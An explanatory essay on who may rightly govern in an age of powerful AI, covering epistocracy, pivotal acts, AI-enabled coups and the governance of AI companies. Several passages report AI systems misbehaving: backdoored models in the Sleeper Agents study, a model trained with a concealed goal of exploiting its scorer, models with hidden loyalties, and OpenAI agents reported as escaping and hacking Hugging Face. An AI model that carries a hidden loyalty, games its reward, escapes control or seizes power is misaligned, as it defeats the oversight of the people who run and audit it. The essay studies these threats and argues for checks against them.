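In Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates compares a democratic city to a ship. Its owner is big and strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over who should steer, though none of them has learned how, and they drug the owner and seize the helm. They regard the one man who has studied the stars, winds and seasons as a useless stargazer. Plato thought cities treat philosophers the same way, and that no city would be well governed until philosophers ruled.

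A ship's navigator should decide how to avoid a reef, but as the philosopher Renford Bambrough pointed out in 1956, the navigator doesn't choose where the ship is going. Plato, who compared ruling to navigation, could reply that his philosophers know what is good, and so know the right destination too. An AI developer can't make this reply, because knowing how to train a model is more like knowing how to steer. Plato also feared that rulers who owned property would rule for their own benefit, so he forbade them to own any or even handle gold, which would disqualify every founder of an AI company.

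John Stuart Mill wanted everyone to have a vote but thought some people should have more than one. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, three or four for a manufacturer, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. He later added that the educated must never have enough extra votes to outvote everybody else. In a town of 1,000 voters where 100 professionals have six votes each and everyone else has one, the professionals would lose by 600 votes to 900, which Mill would allow. If there were 200 professionals, they would win by 1,200 to 800, so he would have to give them fewer votes each. The head of an AI company, presumably a manufacturer on this scale, would get three or four votes in an electorate of millions.

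### Brennan's competent voters

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the American philosopher Jason Brennan imagines one jury that convicts a defendant without paying attention to the trial, and another that convicts a man because he is Muslim. He argues that nobody should enforce these verdicts, even if the defendants happen to be guilty, because the jurors reached them in an unacceptable way. His general principle is that it is unjust to take away people's liberty or property by force, or greatly alter their prospects, if the people who made the decision were incompetent or morally unreasonable, or if they made it incompetently.

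Voters choose governments that can tax people, imprison them and take them to war, and a citizen who thinks the voters chose foolishly still has to live with the result. So Brennan would restrict voting to citizens who can demonstrate competence. He calls this a moderate form of epistocracy, or rule by those who know. He doesn't think it would be perfectly just, because it seems to break the requirement that political power rest on grounds to which nobody has a reasonable objection, but he considers rule by incompetent voters worse.

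That requirement comes from David Estlund, whose *Democratic Authority* (2008) contains the best-known reply to epistocracy. Estlund grants that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know more of the better answers. He denies that this gives them authority over everyone else, and calls the belief that it does the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" Reasonable people can object to any test of political wisdom, and those who pass it may share unnoticed biases.

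Brennan answers that he isn't putting experts in charge. As the economist Bryan Caplan recounts in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan agrees that expertise is not a sufficient reason to hold power over others. He argues for taking power away from people who are unfit to have it, which is different from giving someone else power over them.

This reply works for Brennan, but it doesn't support someone who claims the right to rule because he leads in technology. If a country disqualified its most ignorant voters, millions of competent ones would remain, each with one vote. An AI executive who knew nothing about pensions or foreign policy might also be disqualified.

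Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, also accuses Brennan of confusing competence with trustworthiness. A voter who understands a tax may use that knowledge to shift it onto someone else. In a symposium on Brennan's later book, *Against Democracy*, the law professor Ilya Somin accepted much of Brennan's case against ignorant majorities. But in a summary published by Reason, Somin suggests that people may not know enough to make epistocracy work well.

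### Many minds against one

The political scientist Hélène Landemore disputes the assumption that the best-informed people make the best decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large group of people who think in different ways can do better than a few experts. Part of her case rests on a piece of mathematics that the social scientist Scott Page made well known:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses

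Suppose a bridge will cost €50 million, and three citizens guess 30, 60 and 75. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The variance of their guesses is 350. Subtracting this from 375 gives 25, which is the squared error of their average guess, 55. An expert who guesses 58 is closer than any of the three citizens, but not as close as their average.

A thousand copies of an AI model that all give an estimate of 58 would do no better than one copy, because the variance is zero. But a model with an estimate of 52 is more accurate than the citizens, so this argument for democracy weakens as AI improves. Landemore's case may still hold where citizens know things that no model has learned, such as which street floods in winter. Rost points out that Landemore assumes all minds involved work in broadly similar ways, and that it remains open whether diversity would still help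 against a very different kind of mind.

### Letting AI make public decisions

Some of the usual doubts about epistocracy seem to disappear if the expert is a machine. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) lists three grounds for entrusting government to AI. It may judge more accurately because it detects more, more consistently because it has no moods, and more fairly because it has no interests of its own. The paper replies that being able to detect errors doesn't entitle anyone to decide which errors matter. An AI system might correctly report that hospital waiting lists are growing and that a dangerous road needs rebuilding. If there is only enough money to address one of these problems, the choice depends on what people value.

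An AI system with no interests of its own can still serve the interests of the people who maintain it, so putting one in office does not guarantee neutrality. Albania tried this in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. That December, a court put the director of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest during an investigation into suspected tender-rigging.

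In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, the philosopher Sean Donahue (2025) assumes that such problems can be solved and considers an AI that decides better than any person or group. He thinks the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to it, but he still rejects AI rule because it would leave a people too little opportunity to achieve anything morally important together. Citizens who come to see that slavery is wrong and abolish it have done something admirable, but they would merely be complying if a machine ordered abolition. Mill similarly worried that a benevolent despot's subjects would grow passive. Donahue's objection is weaker when more is at stake, since an enslaved person would care more about how soon abolition came than about who deserved the credit.

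People can use an expert system without making it the ruler. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that the public and its representatives need to decide who should have power and within what limits, but can leave technical questions to engineers. Parliaments already treat central banks roughly this way.

That arrangement works only while the public can still change its mind. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that if people believed a system was superintelligent, their permission would become unconditional, because nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgment. It recommends using AI summaries of public opinion to help citizens understand themselves, without making the summaries binding.

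### A world led by democracies

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine and economic development. Its section on world politics proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot would be a share of AI's benefits for countries that support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off taking the same bargain. Tegmark (2024) quotes the main passage in *The Hopium Wars* and then attacks it.

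Amodei's reason is mainly defensive. He fears that AI will help dictators overpower other countries and abuse their own people, so he wants democracies to be able to "set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world (quoted in North, 2025). He therefore wants democracies to decide how AI is used as well as lead in it. He does not claim that they should govern other countries, but his plan would put pressure on how those countries govern themselves. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomes that pressure as a peaceful way to encourage democratic reform.

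Amodei has since said more about limits. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he still wants to arm democracies with AI, but would forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published that June, he describes the coalition as one of sovereign states, "each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs". He also worries that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with AI on their own. But he still wants the coalition to use both incentives and pressure. Members would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, and the costs of staying outside would be clear. Anthropic also wrote in 2026 that it hoped democracies would have a "commanding lead" by 2028.

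A government that joins the coalition agrees to its conditions, but it is hard to see what authority the coalition has over anyone else. Winning an election gives a government authority only over its own country. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even if all of them voted for a rule about how AI may enter the world, the other 96% would have had no say in it.

Self-defence doesn't require a right to govern. Refusing to sell advanced chips to a hostile army is like refusing to lend an axe to a violent neighbour, which you can do without having any right to run his household. Withholding a cancer drug that AI had discovered until a government changed its constitution would be more like owning the only well in a drought and giving water only to families who live as you like, which is a way of ruling them. In his essays, Amodei proposes sharing medical benefits within the coalition,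 but he doesn't say exactly what outsiders would go without.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, but other countries should ask whether that government is aggressive. Amodei accepts that the Chinese people would probably suffer most from AI-enabled repression by their government. Their suffering could justify outside help, but they have not appointed the coalition to act for them.

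He compares his carrot to Atoms for Peace, the programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology that President Eisenhower announced in 1953. It asked recipients to use the technology peacefully but didn't require them to be democracies. The United States supplied the Shah's Iran with a research reactor, which started up in 1967 and was still there after the revolution of 1979. If a coalition shares AI with a friendly government, the government that replaces it may likewise inherit the technology.

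Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thinks the lead would be worthless for another reason. He expects developers to build AI at or above human level before anyone can control it, in which case the winner could not set any terms. He would prefer each country to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, allow the AI tools that meet them, and hold back anything more powerful until its makers can show that they control it.

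### What engineers owe their country

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska make a more national case in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They argue that American technology companies owe their success to the country that protected them and paid for much of the early research. In their view, engineers have wasted their talent on advertising and shopping apps and ought to help defend the country instead. They also argue that the United States should build AI weapons because its adversaries will build them anyway. According to Fortune (2026), Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book in April 2026 that calls the obligation to help defend the country a "moral debt" and supports bringing back the military draft. DW reports that critics saw "techno-fascism" in the summary.

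Most of the book's argument is about leading in technology and serving the state. If engineers owe a debt to their country, that debt gives them duties to it, not a right to govern it, and the elected government would decide what to ask of them. Karp himself recognised this limit, in terms Estlund would have little reason to dispute. He wrote in a 2020 letter to investors that Silicon Valley's engineers may know more than most people about building software, but don't know more about how society should be organised or what justice requires.

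The 22 points go further, since they include conscription, which is a question about how to organise society. Karp has as much right as anyone to argue for it, but his company also sells software on which the armed forces depend. A critique published by Common Dreams in 2026 argues that such firms should be treated as vendors, with no right to try to shape the military budget or foreign policy. That is too strict if it bars them from arguing their case, as trade unions and churches do. The danger comes when officials can't refuse a supplier because they have no replacement for its software.

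### Founders and the right to leave

The technology investor Balaji Srinivasan thinks that founders may govern people who have chosen them. In *The Network State* (2022), he describes an online community that forms around a founder and a shared moral aim, buys land in several countries with its members' money, and eventually wins diplomatic recognition. Members join by signing a digital contract and can leave when they like, so a founder who governs badly would lose members to a rival.

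This is a better answer on consent than most states can give. It also means the founder's right to govern would come from the members' agreement. His technical skill might attract them, but it would give him no authority over people who stayed away.

The argument then depends on whether members can leave. They need somewhere to go, the money to get there, and a way to take their property with them. Srinivasan's contract would give an administrator some power over a member's digital life. If that included the power to freeze her savings, she would have little freedom to leave. Her children would also live under the contract without having signed it.

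In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described another difficulty. When a service gets worse, the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and those who stay lose the people who would have complained most effectively. In a network state, the poorest members might be left under a worse government with nobody to challenge it.

AI makes leaving a state less useful, because the same few models can be in use everywhere. *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (2020) imagines rival systems of rule by algorithm in open-border states, with people free to move to the one they prefer. If 100 such states all ran on models from three companies, a resident would have only three suppliers to choose from. She might move to escape a model that had wrongly judged her a fraud and find that her new bank used the same one.

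People also cannot leave an arrangement they never joined. If 10,000 members of a network state agreed to develop a dangerous AI system, they would have consented to the risk only for themselves, not for the other eight billion people exposed to it.

### Taking charge in an emergency

Some people who worry about AI causing a catastrophe make an argument that relies on neither wisdom nor consent:

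1. AI far more capable than humans could kill everyone if its developer made a serious mistake.
2. Several developers are close behind the leader, and at least one of them will be careless.
3. Governments will be too slow to stop the careless one.
4. Whoever first builds such AI safely could use it to stop the others.
5. So the first to succeed should take charge and stop them, with or without permission.

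Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls a step of this kind a "pivotal act". His example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, though he says this is not his actual plan.

Estlund strongly criticizes experts' claims to rule, but one of his examples gives this argument some support. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the others. The passenger has a duty to obey her even if he refuses to accept her authority, because refusing would be wrong in that situation. So an emergency can give someone authority that nobody voted for. But the airline trained and appointed the attendant beforehand, the passengers can see the wreckage, and her authority ends when everyone is safe. An AI developer that took charge would have appointed itself. It would also hold much of the evidence for the danger,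 and the danger would last as long as anyone else could build AI.

Even honest developers could misjudge the danger. Suppose each of five has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it must take over. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. A developer therefore has a strong reason to convince somebody else before acting.

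The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that even planning a pivotal act is harmful, since other developers and governments will see the planner as a threat. Amodei shares some of this caution. He has written that the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake leads to a backlash in practice.

None of this refutes the argument in every case. If a company knew that a rival was about to release a lethal system and could stop it by disabling one data centre, most people would probably forgive the company for acting without permission. But they would probably also expect it to give up that power once the danger had passed, as they would expect a passenger who grabbed the steering wheel when the driver fainted to give it back once the car had stopped.

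For a longer emergency, a temporary power would need permission from someone other than its holder, an end date, and review by people who can cancel it. Under South Africa's constitution, for example, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Extensions after the first need the support of 60% of the assembly's members, and courts can rule the emergency invalid.

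These conditions are much harder to enforce against someone with a large lead in AI. Legislators would have to rely on the developer's evidence when granting the power, and judges might not understand the decisions they were reviewing. When the time ran out, somebody would have to make the holder stop. Rost argues that an institution must be able to shut down an AI authority without having to be more capable than the AI, and that this ability must be guaranteed technically as well as legally. An assembly could vote to end the emergency, but the vote would achieve little if the holder's AI ran the army's communications and the AI's engineers ignored the result.

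Emergency powers can outlast their purpose even when the holder obeys the law. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. Before it ended two years later, parliament wrote versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law until the end of 2020. Parliament then extended them, and in 2021 it made them permanent.

The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months in office, and for about three centuries they generally complied. In 82 BC, after his own army had captured Rome, Sulla became dictator with no time limit, and although he eventually resigned, nobody could have forced him to.

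## How control of AI can become control of a state, and the checks proposed

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. When Sulla first marched on Rome, in 88 BC, all but one of his senior officers deserted rather than lead an army against their own city, but his soldiers followed him and he took the city. AI could do much of the work that rulers have needed people for, so a ruler who controlled it might need far fewer people.

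### The people who can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon told him to break down the doors and drag the members out, but that he did not pass the order on. The 190 members present voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave in before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later, it credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

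Officials can also refuse to obey. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, but civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days. Taxpayers can also constrain a ruler, but this usually takes longer. Charles I ruled England without Parliament for 11 years, but in 1640 he had to recall it because he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots.

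People also obey terrible orders. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it, but other commanders obeyed. The chance that soldiers will refuse makes seizing power riskier, but not impossible.

AI could weaken each of these restraints. An autonomous weapon has no crew who might hesitate. Software could replace many officials, including those who watch everybody else. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and perhaps 180,000 informers for a population of 16 million, roughly one for every 60 citizens. Any of them could leak, defect or do the job badly. AI that read messages and tracked phones might need only a few thousand engineers. If a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, it would have less to fear from angry taxpayers.

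There is historical evidence that refusals have stopped rulers. Nobody has yet seized a state with AI, so the claim that AI will end such refusals is an extrapolation from what it can already do in offices and on battlefields.

### AI systems loyal to a few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three things that would make such a seizure easier. An institution might replace its staff with AI systems that obey only its head. Someone might train a hidden loyalty into AI systems that everyone else believes are neutral. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at skills useful for taking power, such as strategy and hacking. Openly obedient AI would suit a president, who already gives the orders and only needs them carried out. A hidden loyalty would be more useful to an executive or a foreign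 agent, who has no authority to give those orders.

AI that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the old restraint. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should serve their users loyally but never break the law for them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that AI agents follow the law before giving them any official power.

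One difficulty with telling AI to follow the law is that legal duties apply to persons, so strictly speaking a machine has no law to break. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, admits that it is at present a bit like telling cows to follow the law. Designers could avoid this problem by asking whether a person who did the same thing as the AI would be acting illegally. O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, cites Spanish law as a precedent because it already recognises entities without legal personality.

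Orders whose legality is disputed are harder to deal with. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law, and the court took more than three months to rule on Yoon's case, while an AI system would have had minutes to decide whether to obey. It could apply the rule many armies give their soldiers, that they must disobey manifestly unlawful orders. An order to storm a parliament to stop a vote probably meets that standard, but a careful plotter would try to make every order look routine.

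If a government's AI handles 100,000 instructions a day and wrongly refuses one in 10,000, officials will face ten such refusals every day. They will soon demand an override, which a plotter could use too. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law before giving an order. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without its consent, so officials who refused only illegal orders had little left to refuse.

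Developers can publish the rules they train their models to follow, so outsiders can see whether the rules favour anyone. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It instructs Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers only the company's general-access models, and a specialised model for a government may have different rules. Publishing the rules also doesn't prove the training worked.

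Auditors could look for loyalties that the published rules don't mention, but their tests can miss behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and an auditor who tested the model only with the 2023 date would not have found it.

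The following year, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. The study tested only one model with one planted goal, but it suggests that outside auditors need nearly as much access as a company's own staff.

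Auditors also have to know that the model they examined is the one in use. A digital fingerprint called a hash can show whether two files are identical, but someone has to compare the hashes again after every update, including on classified networks.

Sole access to powerful AI is easier to fix in principle, by giving legislatures, courts and public auditors AI as capable as the executive's. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, has a little over 3,000 employees, while the executive branch has about two million civilians. If the executive added a million AI analysts and the auditors added none, the auditors could not keep up. Equal tools would help, unless every branch bought them from the same supplier. If that supplier's model had a hidden loyalty, it would affect legislators and judges as well as the president.

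Whistleblowers have exposed many abuses without any new technology. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing employees working on safety who report a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk by deaths, injuries and damage from a single incident, so an employee who discovered a hidden loyalty in a model might struggle to show that it qualified. Automation also makes whistleblowing less likely, because there may be nobody to witness wrongdoing if AI systems do most of the work of training the next model.

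### States that depend on a few suppliers

A company can gain power over a state without planning to. In 2022 Ukraine's armed forces relied on Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk refused a request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. He may have been right to worry about escalation, but most people would expect a government to make that wartime decision.

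A state that ran its tax office, courts and police on one company's models would leave many of their decisions to that company. The company could refuse service, or it could influence policy through the advice its models gave. If officials used a model for 10,000 decisions a day and a hidden bias changed one in 200, the bias would change 50 decisions a day, and no single official would be likely to notice a pattern.

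A government can use its contract to insist on running the model on its own machines and keeping enough trained staff to do the essential work by hand. This protection weakens as the model becomes outdated and as finance ministers who need savings are tempted to cut staff who seem idle. Competition between suppliers gives more lasting protection, but where a government has no real alternative supplier, much depends on who can overrule the people running the company.

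### Who can overrule the companies

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, notes that the leading AI companies all claim to work for the benefit of humanity. By December 2026, several arrangements existed to hold them to that claim. Anthropic has an independent trust, and OpenAI answers to a charitable foundation. Both companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Six companies signed a White House accord on safety in September, and some states have their own laws.

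| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who can remove | What is enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees choose their successors, under the original design | The trust can remove a majority of the company's directors | Shareholders can sue the directors |
| OpenAI's foundation | Its directors choose their successors | The foundation can replace the company's directors | State attorneys general can enforce charity law and the 2025 agreement |
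| Embedded evaluators | The company | The company | Nothing directly |
| White House accord | Each company picks its auditor and board committee | The company | Nothing |
| California's frontier AI act | Voters elect the attorney general, who enforces it | Voters | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The legal right to dismiss a company's leader may mean little in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had no duty to make money for investors, but Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity all pressed for his return, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. He was back after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

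Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors at the time that the same thing couldn't happen there. The company has since further separated voting power from investment. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the company's five classes of shares. The public buys Class A shares, with one vote each. A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters that shareholders decide. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove most of the board. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, but it could appoint directors who would.

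Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company designed the trust so that its five trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the trust had four members in October, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when a trustee left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who can hope for a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if she owns no shares.

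The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, so a structure meant to restrain the managers gave one of them a say in choosing directors.

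The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each holds more than 240 million Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives an opening price of $111.50, which made each founder's shares worth about $27 billion. The founders may still care about the mission, but they would lose a great deal if they slowed the company down.

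Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance profit against its mission. Shareholders in a listed company of this kind can sue the directors over that balance if they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Before Anthropic was listed, its shareholders needed the full 2%, worth about $19 billion at its May valuation. Going public may have put more pressure on Anthropic to make profits, but it also made it easier for shareholders to defend the mission in court.

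Winning a lawsuit would be much harder, because the law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve. Members of the public can't sue on this ground. The Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) also finds that Anthropic's filing for the listing leaves the company "wiggle room".

OpenAI's foundation holds a special Class N share. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this share would let the foundation control the company's board even if it sold its 26% stake. But *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a web page by critics of the company, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they have to restrain a company that they also run. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety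 researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline set in OpenAI's agreement with California.

OpenAI's foundation is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Much of that wealth presumably depends on OpenAI's value, so a decision that hurt the company could also leave the foundation with less to give away.

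Public officials have more power over the foundation than over an ordinary shareholder because it is a charity. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) announced concessions meant to protect the charity's assets and give safety priority. A year later, Bonta sued the company. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he blames it for the July attack in which its escaped AI agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Delaware had also approved OpenAI's restructuring, and *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Justice has subpoenaed the company.

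California's suit also names the foundation as a defendant, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Bonta's office claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and an independent one, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has tested the allegations. The state sued only after the attack, under general laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices.

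### Evaluators, auditors and state law

Evaluators working inside a company might notice problems before they affect anyone outside it. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's September pledges are voluntary, so each company can decide which evaluators to let in and when to ask them to leave, and an evaluator who wants to stay may soften her criticism.

A broken pledge could still have legal consequences. Part of California's case is that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls. A company that boasted of its outside evaluators and then quietly shut them out might face a similar complaint. Breaking a vaguer promise carries less legal risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," and a judge seems unlikely to find that he had broken that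 promise.

The White House accord has four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks both, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that the accord sets no single method of testing. The accord names risks including hacking and biological and chemical threats. It also asks companies to monitor alignment, which an auditor could interpret as covering hidden loyalties, though one hired by the company might not.

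Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting but didn't sign, and quotes Trump calling the text "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding". A constitution normally binds the government too, but the accord places no obligations on the president. It does leave room for Congress or an agency to turn its measures into law later.

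States have gone further. California's act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also disclose how much they use outside assessors, though the act as passed in 2025 doesn't require them to hire any. A $1 million fine is also small for such companies. Moran puts Anthropic's revenue at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1 million about every 12 minutes.

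Lawmakers in California and Illinois have turned to outside audits to make up for this weakness. Whether an audit law works depends largely on who picks and pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accountants Arthur Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors and created a public board to inspect them. AI audits would need similar protection, as well as the access to training data that determined the outcome of the experiment by Marks and colleagues.

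### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Evaluators and auditors might catch a company or a president who breaks the rules. They would be less useful if every rule stayed in place but the people in power no longer had a reason to look after everyone else. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) fear that this reason will disappear once AI can do all the work that regular people do.

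The idea of an "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse". A government that sells oil can pay its soldiers without taxing its people, so it has less need to educate them, keep them healthy or listen to them. AI would have the same effect as oil. Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) summarises the worry as a weaker incentive to invest in people.

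Taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls now bring in more than 80% of American federal revenue. Suppose a government raises $85 of every $100 from people and $15 from companies. If half the people stopped working and paying taxes, it would lose $42.50. If AI reversed those shares, so that companies paid $85 and people paid $15, the same strike would cost the government $7.50, and it could more easily wait for the strikers to give up.

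The evidence for the resource curse is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Applying the resource curse to AI is extrapolation, and so is assuming that AI will replace nearly all paid work. Even Drago discusses obstacles to automation, such as skills that people can't easily write down.

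Norway's example suggests that one check is to give citizens firm claims on the new wealth before governments stop needing their work. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil income since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could. Voters could still punish the politicians responsible at the next election. If a government needed its citizens only for their votes, those votes would matter more, but the government would have less reason to keep elections fair.

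### Losing influence without a plotter

People might lose control even if nobody wanted to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that small advances in AI could slowly erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state. All three serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. A shop needs customers and staff, and a government needs clerks and voters.

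Suppose a bank lets AI approve its loans because its competitors' AI is faster. The regulator can't keep up, so it uses AI to supervise the bank. Legislators then use AI to summarise the regulator's reports, and journalists use it to summarise the legislators' debates. Each decision is sensible, and anybody who refused would fall behind. After 20 years, people still hold all the offices, but few understand what they are approving.

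AI that refuses unlawful orders does not help here, because nobody has given an unlawful order. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence and governments to limit how fast AI's influence grows, with international coordination. This check has the same problem as a voluntary slowdown. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss as unintentional and spread over many actors. In its account, much of the remedy would come late, through managing how society adopts AI and meeting the needs of people who have lost their jobs.

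Part of the mechanism is already visible. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using software that scored them for risk. For years the courts mostly sided with the authority, but a few lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept pursuing the matter, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The case shows people losing influence over an automated system and then regaining some of it, and the claim that they will one day be unable to regain it is an extrapolation.

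*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes an assumption behind such forecasts, that AI will keep improving without interruption while society breaks down. Building AI takes enormous investment, reliable electricity and political stability. If mass unemployment left people unable to buy what AI companies' customers sell, the AI companies might run out of money for data centres long before humanity lost control. This is a good objection to forecasts of a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring about the crisis that would interrupt that decline, because frightened people often accept a strong ruler.

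### Whether institutions would resist

Political power takes more than intelligence. Patel (2026) remarks in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve goals across many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin had an office, a party and thousands of people who owed him their jobs, and a clever machine has none of these. This weakens the case that AI would take power for itself, but it is a weaker reply to *AI-Enabled Coups*, which describes a danger from people who already hold office and lack only obedient staff.

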